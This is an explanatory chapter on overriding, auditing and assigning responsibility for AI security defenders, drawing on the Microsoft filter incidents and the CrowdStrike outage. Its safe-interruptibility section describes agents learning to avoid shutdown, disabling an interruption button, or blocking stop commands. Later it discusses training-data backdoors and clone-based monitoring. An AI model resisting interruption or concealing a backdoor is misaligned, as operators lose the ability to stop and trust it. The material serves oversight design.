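By default, only administrators can view or release email that Microsoft's filter has quarantined as malware, but they can write a policy that gives users more control. If the filter wrongly blocks a message, an administrator can report it to Microsoft and temporarily allow similar messages. Security teams can also set up unfiltered mailboxes to examine what the filter would have removed.

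CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company's sensor, the program that monitors each computer, can "observe, detect or prevent" a behaviour, depending on the customer's policy. Detecting without preventing works as an audit-only mode. The operator can run a new detection this way for two weeks, count the harmless programs it would have blocked, and then decide whether to turn blocking on. During that time the detection stops no attacks, and the operator doesn't find out how much harm a wrong block would do.

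### From a button to a working override

An override stops a wrong action only if someone sees the alert in time and recognises the mistake, and the control then works. In an invented example, staff see 70% of alerts about wrong actions in time and recognise the mistake in 90% of those, and the control works 98% of the time when they use it. They stop about 62% of the wrong actions (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98).

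The three percentages can be multiplied because each covers only the cases that passed the previous step. If each had been measured across all wrong actions instead, the product would be right only if the three kinds of failure were independent. Otherwise, the true share could be anywhere from 58%, if no two failures occurred in the same case, to 70%, if the failures overlapped completely.

During a major attack, all three figures may be lower than on a quiet day. If they fell to 40%, 70% and 90%, staff would stop only 25% of wrong actions. The 90% for correct judgement in the first calculation may be optimistic even for a quiet day. In Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, analysts correctly judged only 46% of the harmless emails that the agent had wrongly called malicious. Using 46% instead lowers the result of the first calculation to about 32%.

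An operator can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. Making the control perfectly reliable would raise the original 62% only to 63%, but seeing 90% of the alerts in time would raise it to 79%.

How quickly staff must override a defender depends on the action. Suppose an alert takes 1 minute to arrive and waits 12 minutes in a queue, an analyst needs 5 minutes to judge it, and the control takes 2 minutes to work. A response after 20 minutes can rescue a payment due in an hour, but it can't prevent a deletion that finishes in three seconds. A late override still helps when harm builds up gradually. If an isolated server costs 500 a minute, reconnecting it after 20 minutes limits the loss to 10,000, compared with 30,000 after an hour. For such actions, the average time to reversal is more informative than the share of mistakes that staff stop.

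### Microsoft's mail filter in 2025

In April 2025, a learned model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, twice wrongly marked legitimate messages as spam. The first incident lasted from 09:04 UTC on 22 April to 11:04 on 24 April, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. It mainly affected emails with links to Adobe.

The second incident began less than a day later, at 09:24 UTC on 25 April, and affected messages from Gmail accounts. In notices quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*, Microsoft said that its model had flagged legitimate messages because they resembled messages used in spam attacks. Microsoft reported in its final update, on 1 May, that it had returned to the previous model. It then monitored the service and confirmed that the rollback had worked.

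The rollback corrected the verdicts, but only about six days after the first errors. Returning to an older model doesn't by itself move misfiled messages back to the inbox or tell a recipient that an urgent one is waiting elsewhere. The older model may also lack the improvements the vendor wanted from the new one.

Accounts differ on where the Gmail messages went. Digitpatrox reports that the filter moved them to the junk folder, where recipients could find them. Borncity's *Exchange Online* (2025) and *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* (2025), by an administrator, janakkhadka, report that it quarantined them. The filter may have sent some messages to junk and quarantined others.

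The difference affects which override would have worked. Microsoft said custom allow rules may have kept customers' Gmail messages out of the junk folder. But its filter ignores many such rules when it classifies a message as "high confidence" phishing, the label janakkhadka reported. An administrator could have written a correct exception for such a message and seen no effect.

Administrators also need to know when the vendor's model is at fault, or they may spend hours checking their own settings. The forum user janakkhadka wrote that the incident didn't at first appear on the organisation's service-health page, and learned the incident number from another user.

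Microsoft's filters have had other failures of this kind, though the cause isn't always a learned model. AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) reproduces a notice that attributes the errors to a recent change to the model that filters outgoing mail. From 5 to 12 February 2026, the service again quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft's service alert, *EX1227432* (2026), gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule about web addresses, so the incident is not evidence that a learned model failed. Microsoft released the wrongly quarantined messages as part of the repair, but some probably arrived too late to be useful.

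### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices by Microsoft's count (IT Brew, 2025). The update contained behavioural rules for the sensor, which CrowdStrike stresses are separate from its learned models, so the outage was not a false positive by a learned defender. The outage is still relevant because a learned defender also depends on updates and on software that runs with high privileges.

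CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through several steps.

1. In February 2024 the company released a sensor that could look for attacks on the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first few updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never needed to read it.
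3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out an update that required a particular value for the 21st input. The program that checks updates approved it, because that program also expected 21 inputs.
4. Sensors tried to read the missing value and read past the end of the list in memory. Part of the sensor runs inside the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had already crashed. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* says that the workaround required manual work on each affected device. One campus IT team, which had 2,500 crashed machines, told IT Brew that it had needed some time to organise itself. It later decided to define roles and a chain of command for such incidents.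 By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

Customers had more control over CrowdStrike's learned models than over its rules. The models came with new versions of the sensor, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty rules arrived through a separate channel that this setting didn't cover, so staying behind didn't protect sensors on version 7.11 or later. An audit-only setting would presumably not have helped either, because the update was meant to gather telemetry and the crash happened when the sensor read the rules, before blocking anything.

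Afterwards CrowdStrike began releasing these updates in stages. Each update goes to a small group of machines first and moves to a larger group only if it causes no problems there. Customers can now decide where and when to install updates. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that they can keep machines on a particular version and set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines. The sensor can also detect when a computer keeps crashing and automatically switch it to a safe mode, which addresses the damage that the rollback couldn't repair. These are the company's own descriptions, though it also hired two outside firms to review the code.

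Releasing an update in stages delays its protection as well as any faults. For example, an update might go to 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them, with two hours between stages. If a fault crashes machines within minutes, at most 1% of them will crash before the vendor stops the release. But most machines wait four hours for every new detection, and CrowdStrike reports that the average criminal intruder reaches a second system in 29 minutes. This is awkward for owners of critical machines, who want both late updates and early protection. Staging may also miss slow or rare faults. A new model that mistakes payroll software for malware could pass every stage if the software runs only once a month.

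### Exceptions and blind spots

An exception is often the quickest way to stop a repeated false alarm, but the defender then stops checking whatever the exception covers. If the operator exempts the backup program's folder, an intruder who can write to that folder can put malware there. If the operator exempts every email from a supplier's domain, an attacker who takes over one of the supplier's accounts gets past the filter.

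Narrow exceptions are safer but harder to maintain. The operator could exempt only the exact file, identified by its fingerprint, but the exception would stop working as soon as the backup company released an update. Exempting every program with that company's signature would keep the exception working after updates, but would also exempt any faulty driver the company has signed. A reasonable compromise is to exempt the signed program only from the rule about rewriting files, only on the payroll server, and only while backups run. Other rules can still catch an intruder who misuses the program.

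Exceptions also need an expiry date. An operator that adds ten a week and never removes any has 520 after a year, and few people will remember why most of them exist. If each expires after 30 days, only about 43 are in force at a time. Microsoft's default is 30 days for entries that allow a domain, email address, file or web address, and it automatically removes or extends them according to what it learns during that period. Entries for senders that appear to forge another address never expire by default, so the operator has to review those.

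When an exception is about to expire, the operator should check whether the defender would still flag the exempt file. If it would not, the exception only adds risk. If it would, the reviewer needs a record of the override that shows who asked for the exception and why.

### Learning from corrections

Corrections to a defender seem worth using as training data, but they cover only the cases that people saw, and people see some kinds of mistake far more often than others. Users complain when a filter blocks a message they expected, but they may never notice when it lets through a well-made phishing email.

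Suppose a filter blocks 100 harmless messages and delivers 100 malicious ones. Users report 60 of the harmless messages but only 5 of the malicious ones. The filter then looks too strict, because reports of blocked harmless messages outnumber reports of delivered malicious ones by 12 to 1, even though it made equal numbers of both mistakes. A vendor that retrained the model on these reports would probably make it too lenient.

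Developers can give rarely reported mistakes more weight. If a filter makes 100 mistakes of each of two kinds, and people report 60 of one and 5 of the other, weights of 1/0.60 and 1/0.05 bring both counts back to 100. This works only if the developers know the reporting rates and the reported cases resemble the unreported ones. They can estimate the rates by having people examine a random sample of all messages, including delivered ones that nobody reported.

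The lack of a correction is weak evidence that a verdict was right, because analysts may accept a wrong verdict out of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily. If the vendor counts uncorrected verdicts as confirmed, the model then trains on its own mistakes. Corrections can also be wrong, for example if an attacker who controls an employee's account repeatedly marks phishing emails as safe. Before releasing a retrained model, developers should therefore test it on files or messages that experts have labelled separately.

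### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

A reinforcement-learning defender that learns while it works may also learn from being overridden, in ways nobody intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although carrying boxes in is the more important job.

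A network defender could be affected in the same way. If analysts cancel half of its isolations, it may learn to prefer a weaker action that nobody cancels. If they cancel isolations only during office hours, and its inputs include the time of day, it may learn to isolate machines at night.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that learn neither to avoid nor to seek interruptions. In their method, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action and leaves the task unchanged. The probability that the agent takes action a becomes:

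θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose a by itself, and π_INT(a) is the probability of a under the behaviour the operator imposes. The variable I, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the situation warrants an interruption, and θ is the probability that a warranted interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if its own choices still approach, over time, those that would be best if there were no further interruptions.

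Whether an agent has this property depends on how it estimates future rewards. Suppose a defender inspects a server and can then either isolate it, which the defender values at 10, or wait, which it values at 2. Analysts replace half the isolations with waiting. Inspecting brings no immediate reward, and training multiplies the next step's value by 0.9.

- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best next action, whatever happens in practice. It moves its estimate for inspecting towards 0.9 × 10 = 9.
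- Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Half the time this gives 9 and half the time 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, for an average of 5.4.

If another action is worth 7, the Q-learning agent will keep inspecting servers, but the analysts' interventions will teach the Sarsa agent to avoid inspecting them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) add in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's choices directly, have the same weakness as Sarsa and that a modification can sometimes fix it.

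The Q-learning proof assumes a fixed environment with a finite number of situations, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action in each. But a company network changes constantly and has an attacker in it. The proof also requires θ to stay below 1 while the agent learns, so that interruptions don't prevent it from exploring. One schedule in the paper sets θ to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in the current situation and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would ignore 10% of stop commands after 100 visits to a situation and 1% after 10,000, which few operators would accept.

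A simpler solution is to train the defender in a simulation and stop it from learning once it is in use. Interruptions can't change a fixed policy, so θ can be 1 from the first day. Orseau and Armstrong say the difficulty arises when an agent keeps learning. If the operator later retrains the agent on records of its work, those records need to show the action that took effect. If an analyst changed "isolate" to "wait" but the log still shows "isolate", even Q-learning will underestimate what isolation achieves.

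How the operator halts the defender also matters. In a small test environment built by Leike and colleagues, an agent has to cross a cell that, half the time, holds it until the end of the episode while it loses a point per step. The agent gets the highest reward by taking a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption. A network defender would have a similar incentive if, during training, it kept losing points for the spread of malware after somebody had halted it. The agent that Du and Kiekintveld built for an eight-machine network has no action meant for disabling its controls. But if staff sent stop commands through a machine that such an agent could isolate, the agent could block those commands by isolating the machine. The operator should put that machine outside the defender's authority.

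Agents that learn together are harder to interrupt safely than a single agent, because interrupting one also changes the conditions in which the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies this case.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has specified the right reward, but a security analyst often overrides a defender because the reward left something out, such as a penalty for isolating a server during a backup. A safely interruptible agent is designed to learn the task as if the override would never happen again, so it may propose isolating the payroll server again the next day. Somebody has to correct the reward, the permissions or the list of exceptions separately.

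### When the vendor hosts the model

An operator that runs a defender on its own machines can disconnect it as a last resort. When the vendor hosts the model, the vendor decides which version runs and which of the customer's instructions take effect. In the Gmail incident, customers had to wait for Microsoft to restore the earlier model.

Microsoft also refuses some exceptions. When its filter classifies an email as malware or high-confidence phishing, Microsoft ignores the customer's lists of allowed senders, domains and network addresses, as well as most mail rules that would let the message through. Customers can't turn this behaviour off. Microsoft introduced it one type of override at a time, and Petri reproduces an early notice of the change for phishing. A user called ExMSW4319 asked on Microsoft's forum what customers should do if the filter kept holding a sender's harmless messages.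 The documented remedy is to report each false positive and allow the messages temporarily.

Microsoft says that customers' lists were too broad and did more harm than good, and that the filter has a low false-positive rate for high-confidence phishing. It also reports that users are 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine. That is a good reason to quarantine dangerous messages instead of sending them to junk, but it doesn't show how often customers' exceptions were correct. Microsoft's explanation also doesn't include the false-positive rate itself. The policy probably protects many small organisations that have nobody to maintain their lists. A hospital that knows its laboratory's email system well may be worse off, because it can't act on that knowledge until it has reported a message.

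Microsoft allows exceptions to the policy for simulated phishing exercises and for security teams' mailboxes. The policy also applies only if a customer's mail goes directly to Microsoft. A customer that first routes its mail through another company's filter gets most of its overrides back, but has to pay for that filter and depend on a second vendor.

Operators can keep more control over response actions than over verdicts. If a hosted model only recommends actions, such as isolating a server, and the operator's own software carries them out, the operator can veto any recommendation. The operator can also halt the defender without the vendor's help by withdrawing the software's access. A hosted language-model agent could still refuse a request its operator needs, such as taking apart live malware during an attack. Operators should try such requests in a drill and keep another tool ready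 for any the model refuses.

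## Records and audits of a defender's decisions

After the operator has reconnected a wrongly isolated server, somebody should find out why the defender isolated it and how often that happens. An audit lets an independent person establish what the defender did, whether the operator's rules allowed it, and whether the defender is reliable in general. Good records can settle the first two for a single incident. Assessing reliability takes random samples and tests, because it covers thousands of decisions that mostly nobody looked at, but the resulting error rate doesn't explain any individual mistake.

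### What a record must contain

The table gives an invented audit record for the incident in which a defender isolated the payroll server at 14:00 because a new backup program was rewriting thousands of files.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Backup program (with its fingerprint) rewrote 4,200 files in 90 seconds |
| Context | Maintenance calendar, last updated three days earlier, lists no work on this server |
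| Versions | Model 14, policy 6, response playbook 3 |
| Score and threshold | 0.93, against a threshold of 0.90 |
| Alternatives | Suspend the backup program; alert an analyst |
| Command | Isolate the server, sent at 14:00:02 |
| Approval | None, and policy 6 requires none for this server |
| Override | Analyst opened the alert at 15:40 and reconnected the server at 16:00 |
| Outcome | No malware; the company missed a payment due at 15:00 |

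For a language-model agent, the record would also need the prompt and everything that the agent's tools returned.

The defender acted within its authority, because the score was above the threshold and policy 6 let it isolate this server without asking. The context entry shows that it made the mistake because its copy of the calendar was three days old, and the company had approved the backup program the day before. An auditor who looked only at the current calendar would find the approval and wrongly conclude that the defender had ignored it, so the record has to keep the context as the defender received it.

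The times also show another fault, which is that nobody opened the alert for 100 minutes. An analyst who had opened it by 14:30 could have reconnected the server before the payment was due. The list of alternatives also gives reason to question the playbook, because suspending the backup program would have stopped the rewriting without disconnecting payroll.

Records should include version numbers because operators change the rules after incidents. If the company adopted a stricter policy 7 the next morning, an auditor who had only that version would wrongly conclude that the defender had broken the rules. Kang and colleagues want each command linked to the exact model, prompt, policy, plug-in and playbook behind it, using identifiers from an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system.

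They also measure evidence completeness, the share of required items available when an incident happens, and suggest 95% as a pass mark. This treats all items as equally important, so a record with 19 of 20 items passes even if the missing one is the command. It would be safer to name a few items whose absence fails the audit outright.

### Keeping the record intact

An intruder who takes over a defender has a reason to delete its log. A defender that can edit its own log may also damage it without an intruder, for example by deleting old records when told to free disk space. SecODD therefore requires the evidence to be kept where the defender can't rewrite it. For high-impact defenders, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel, such as hardware that lets data out but not in. The receiver can't request a lost entry, so entries need consecutive numbers to make gaps visible.

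A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same one. Each log entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody changes entry 500 from "isolate" to "alert", its fingerprint no longer matches the one included in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recompute entry 501 and every entry after it, which a person with full access to the log can do in seconds. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as the auditor. If the operator sends it every hour, the auditor can detect changes to any entry older than the last transmission, but changes to up to an hour of recent entries could go undetected.

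An auditor cannot tell from the chain whether an entry was true when the defender wrote it, or whether the defender failed to write one. Checking this requires logs from other systems. For example, the network switch that cut off the payroll server keeps its own record of the change. If that record shows a disconnection with no matching command in the defender's log, the log is missing an entry.

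### Replay and written reasons

An auditor can rerun a decision using the stored input and model. A fixed classifier should return the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the log records a score of 0.93 and the rerun returns 0.41, then the input, the model version or the log is wrong.

Replay is much less dependable for a language-model agent. The model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can lead to a different investigation. Operators can often reduce the randomness, but small differences in how servers carry out the calculations may remain, and one changed word early on can alter every later step. The agent's decisions also depend on what its tools return, which may have changed by the time of the audit if a suspicious website has gone offline or a compromised server has been cleaned. The auditor should therefore give the agent the tools' original outputs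 instead of running the tools again. This fails if the replayed agent makes a request that the original agent did not, because there is no stored output to return.

Several replays are more informative than one. If the agent isolates the server in 14 of 20 replays, the original decision was probably a close call. If it never isolates the server, the record may lack something that affected the decision. However, an agent that isolates the server 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not doing so in any of 20 replays.

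An auditor may be unable to rerun a decision made by a model in the cloud. After the Gmail incident of April 2025, a customer trying in June to rerun one of the wrong verdicts would have needed Microsoft to keep the withdrawn model and load it on request. Operators can ask for a contract that requires this for a set period, such as a year after each update.

Lohn and colleagues want an agent's written rationale archived. It is useful evidence because an auditor can check its claims. For example, if the agent wrote that the backup program had deleted the server's restore points, and the stored input contains no such deletion, the claim is false. Even if the deletion did happen, it may not be what drove the decision, a limitation that also applies to Project Ire's evidence chain. Replaying the case without the deletion would help to test whether it affected the decision.

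It also matters when the agent logged its rationale. If it did so before sending the command, it can't have written the rationale to fit the outcome. A reinforcement-learning agent usually gives no reasons, so its record should include the value it estimated for each action it rejected.

### Sampling for missed attacks

Many defenders close most alerts without showing them to anyone. Suppose an operator wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of these closed alerts were real attacks. A reviewer picks n closures at random and investigates each one. If the true share of attacks is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.1%:

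0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the reviewer needs about 3,000 closures without a single miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700.

| Share of attacks to rule out | Sample needed with no miss | Sample needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The reviewer has to fix the sample size in advance, because a reviewer who finds a miss and keeps sampling until the numbers look acceptable will pass bad defenders more than 5% of the time.

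A limit of 0.1% may also be too high. If a defender closes 3,000 alerts a day, that limit allows three missed attacks a day. Lowering it to 0.01% would mean reviewing 30,000 closures, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every missed attack they see. If they instead recognised misses at the rates from Bono's phishing trial (54% when they saw the defender's verdict and 83% when they didn't), they would need to review about 5,500 closures with the verdict shown and 3,600 with it hidden. Hiding the verdict takes no extra effort and reduces the number of closures they need to review by about a third.

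Sampling also has to keep pace with model updates. If the vendor changes the model every week, 3,000 closures from one month show the average performance of four or five versions, and the current version may be worse.

Reviewing only the alerts a defender raised, as a SOC naturally does, reveals nothing about the attacks it missed. Suppose analysts check 100 raised alerts and find that 60 were attacks. They would get this result whether the defender had caught all of 60 attacks or only 60 of 6,000. The 60% is a useful measure of wasted effort, but it shouldn't appear in a report as evidence of protection.

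Even a perfect sample of closed alerts omits attacks that set off no alert. An auditor can also sample ordinary events, but attacks are so rare among them that the sample would have to be enormous. Two more practical methods are planting simulated attacks and tracing each intrusion discovered later back through the records to see what the defender decided about it.

### Trial runs without power to act

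An operator can run a defender in an audit-only mode before giving it any authority, then compare what it would have done with what staff did. CrowdStrike offers such a mode for new detections. Kang and colleagues call the approach shadow mode and require an independent evaluation to include evidence from it as well as simulated attacks.

A trial run is a good way to count false alarms because the data come from the operator's own network, including its backup programs and odd working hours. It is less suited to judging a sequence of actions, because from the second decision onwards the defender faces a situation that it would probably not have faced if it had been in charge. Suppose the defender would have isolated an infected laptop, but nobody isolates it. The malware spreads to 40 other machines, and the defender logs 40 more isolations that its first action might have made unnecessary.

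A month's trial may also include no real attacks, so the operator has to plant some. A defender that detects only about 90% of such attacks would still catch 30 out of 30 planted ones 5% of the time, so a perfect score isn't conclusive. Testers also plant attacks using methods they already know. Lohn and colleagues warn that developers may train a defender to suit its tests, which makes people overconfident, and that no set of tests can cover everything.

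### Monitoring against a reference copy

Samples and trials describe past behaviour. In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argue that past behaviour can't justify trust in a learned defender. They distinguish trust, which means delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party does it, from reliance, which means delegating it while keeping some control, above all the power to stop it.

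They start from the premise that trust is justified only if people can estimate how likely the other party is to behave as expected. An attacker can corrupt a learned system so that it behaves normally until a chosen moment. In one study they cite, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a network's training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The network then misread any stop sign with that sticker. Nobody can rule out such a backdoor by testing every possible input, because there are too many. People therefore can't estimate how the system will behave under attack, so trust in it is unwarranted.

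A defender with a backdoor could pass a review of 3,000 closures and then close the one alert that contained the attacker's trigger. The argument is weaker for ordinary mistakes. If the model and the network stay much the same, a random sample from last month is decent evidence about next month's errors. The conclusion also follows partly from the definition, since few sensible operators would hand any task to a person or a program without some control. Taddeo and colleagues do not oppose delegation. Their practical claim, that standards should require continuous control instead of trying to make users trust the system, seems right.

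Taddeo and colleagues recommend three kinds of control. Suppliers should develop models in house and collect and check the training data themselves. They should train the system against simulated attackers, and monitor it around the clock against a clone, a copy of the system running in controlled conditions. Regular simulated attacks on the clone establish a baseline for how the system ought to behave. If the deployed system's behaviour differs from that baseline by more than a set amount, the monitor raises an alert. Taddeo and colleagues think that even a threshold of zero might be workable for systems that meet the other two requirements.

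This monitoring could catch an intruder who alters the deployed model, or a defender that has learned something harmful since installation. It would not catch a backdoor already in the training data, because the clone would have it too. In-house development is supposed to prevent such backdoors, but a malware classifier trained on antivirus votes gets its labels from dozens of other companies.

Comparing the two copies is also difficult. They need the same inputs, because otherwise a difference between them may only reflect different traffic. Language-model agents differ even on identical inputs. If two copies each make 10,000 decisions a day and agree on 97% of them, a threshold of zero produces 300 alerts a day even when nothing is wrong. Taddeo and colleagues concede that their requirements may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products, but want them met in full for national security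 and defence.

### Independent product tests

Most operators can't run tests on this scale, so they rely on outside laboratories. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing company, ran 50 multi-stage attacks against 14 business products in 2026. Its report, *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), names the 11 products that reached the 92% mark for certification but not the other three. An operator whose product isn't listed therefore can't tell whether it failed or wasn't tested.

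Bitdefender reports that its product blocked all 50 attacks at the first stage and wrongly blocked no legitimate programs or actions. That is an excellent result, but 50 attacks is a small sample. A product that misses 6% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The test covers the whole product, so it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from a learned model and how much from fixed rules. It also doesn't cover the exceptions and thresholds a particular operator has set.

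MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes more detail but does not rank the products. It imitates a known group of attackers step by step and records what each product detects. MITRE (2025) imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state espionage group Mustang Panda, and included attacks inside cloud services for the first time.

The 2025 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations included a test in which every action was harmless. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked at least one of them. Some products combined their findings into a handful of alerts per scenario, while others raised hundreds. MITRE dropped one test, on the manipulation of login systems, because the attack was so hard to distinguish from legitimate administration that even its designers could not specify a correct verdict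 well enough to mark the answers.

IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* explains that MITRE names the attackers in its evaluations months in advance, and vendors configure their products for those attackers. Vendors may also change settings during the test, though MITRE marks any detection that came after a change. The results show what a product can detect when its vendor knows what is coming. Results from different years are not comparable because the method changes. In 2021, one attack step could count as several detections, so a careless calculation could give a detection rate above 100%.

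Vendors can also decline to take part. Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew from the 2025 round because it demanded too many resources. Whether or not that was the reason, the results can't show how their products would have performed. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined an alternative, PIVOT, run by the British laboratory SE Labs.

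### Source-code inspection and the Kaspersky ban

Tests examine a product from the outside, and few vendors let outsiders inspect how it works. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025) examined 14 business products and found that all were closed source, with licences that forbid customers to reverse-engineer the software. Only Cisco, Kaspersky and Microsoft advertised transparency centres, where approved visitors can read source code. Microsoft's centres are for governments. Business customers can visit Cisco's and Kaspersky's, where they can also examine detection rules and rebuild the program to check that it matches the public release.

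All 14 vendors had an outside attestation called SOC 2 Type II (SOC here does not mean security operations centre). It covers a company's controls for security, availability and confidentiality, but not how often its detection model is wrong. Only Sophos published letters confirming the results of its security audits, though several others supplied reports on request.

Reading source code can expose a hidden function or a careless fault, but it is less useful for a learned model because the code that runs the model doesn't contain the reasons for its verdicts. Inspectors can rebuild an ordinary program from source and compare it byte by byte with the distributed copy, but retraining a model often produces different weights even from the same data. They can still confirm that the model file in the centre has the same fingerprint as the one on customers' machines, though the result is only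 valid until the next update.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has gone further with inspection than most of its competitors and says it has opened more than ten inspection centres. In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce nevertheless banned it from supplying antivirus and other security software to Americans. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) assessed whether Russia could use Kaspersky's products to harm the United States, and says this risk does not depend on how well the products detect malware. Kaspersky did not dispute that Russian law obliges it to assist the country's security service. Its software runs in the core of the operating system, with access to everything on the machine. The company also controls the updates, so it could install malicious software or withhold protection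 from chosen customers.

Kaspersky offered to let an independent reviewer verify its products, database updates and detection rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security found the proposals insufficient because engineers could design weaknesses into the source code and leaders could change internal data policies at will. It also found that the company could tell Russian hackers which machines ran which vulnerable software, without planting anything. The proposals didn't address updates that the company might deliberately withhold.

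That last objection is the hardest to answer, because a reviewer who examines every update Kaspersky sends cannot detect one that it withholds. Customers in different countries could compare when their updates arrived, but they would discover a delay only after it had left somebody exposed. The Bureau was worried about what the company might have to do later, which an inspection of its current software cannot establish.

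Kaspersky (2024) replied that the decision rested on the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns" instead of a full evaluation of its products. The published reasons do concern what Kaspersky could do. Other security vendors have similar access to their customers' machines, and the decisive difference was which government could give the company orders. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the Bureau assessed the proposed safeguards fairly, because its detailed reply is in a confidential appendix. Inspection is still useful to an operator who mainly fears honest mistakes.

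### Privacy and secrecy

A record complete enough to rerun a defender's decision may contain employees' documents, messages and browsing history. Collecting this data is already contentious. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce found that some products uploaded the full contents of files, including harmless ones, and that some encrypted their traffic, which prevented the researchers from reading it. Deleting the contents after a few weeks protects employees but prevents anyone from rerunning the decision.

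Removing any entry from a hash chain breaks it, so an operator who may need to delete documents can keep them in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain. Staff can then delete a document without disturbing the log, and if somebody later produces a copy, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is the same file. Short items such as names need a random number added before hashing, or anyone could recover them by trying every likely name. The operator should delete that random number together with the item.

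The records would also be useful to attackers. Ghanem points out that attackers can already probe for a threshold that never changes. Publishing every threshold and exception would save them that effort, but secrecy also hides mistakes from the people affected. A reasonable compromise is to publish error rates, sampling methods and the rules for overrides, and to show the thresholds and individual records only to auditors who have agreed to keep them confidential.

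Companies that share their records with outside researchers risk exposing client data and their own weaknesses. Lohn and colleagues suggest controlled sites where defenders could be trained and tested on realistic networks without the defenders' developers seeing all the networks' details. They add that this needs research, because a defender might itself extract some of those details.

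## Who answers for a wrong decision

An audit can show what a defender did wrong without settling who should pay for the damage or fix the cause. A wrong decision can harm the organisation the defender protects, the people who work there, a company whose software the defender flags as malware, and outsiders such as a supplier waiting for payment. Several companies may have been able to prevent the harm. The vendor builds and updates the model, and the operator chooses what the defender may do. Many operators also pay a managed-service provider to watch their alerts, and rent their login system from a cloud provider.

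### One wrong lockout

In an invented example, a manufacturer's payroll clerk logs in from a hotel abroad at 17:00 on a Friday to release the month's wages, which the bank must receive by 19:00. The defender classifies the login as the use of a stolen password and disables the account. The clerk asks the managed-service provider for help at 17:05. The provider has promised to answer urgent requests within an hour, but nobody there reads this one until Monday, so 300 employees get their wages late. Who should answer for the delay depends on what the audit record shows.

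| What the record shows | Who could have prevented the error | How |
|---|---|---|
| A model released that morning gives nearly every hotel login a high score | Vendor | Test it on ordinary business travel first |
| The defender may disable payroll accounts without asking | Operator | Require approval for those accounts on payday |
| The clerk's request waited all weekend | Managed-service provider | Staff the queue as promised |
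| The login service placed the hotel in the wrong country | Cloud provider | Correct its location data |

Responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented the error, mainly because holding them responsible can change what they do next time. If the manufacturer always paid for faults in a model that it can't inspect or alter, the vendor would have less reason to test the next version. Kang and colleagues reasoned similarly when they held the deploying company mainly responsible in their data-migration example.

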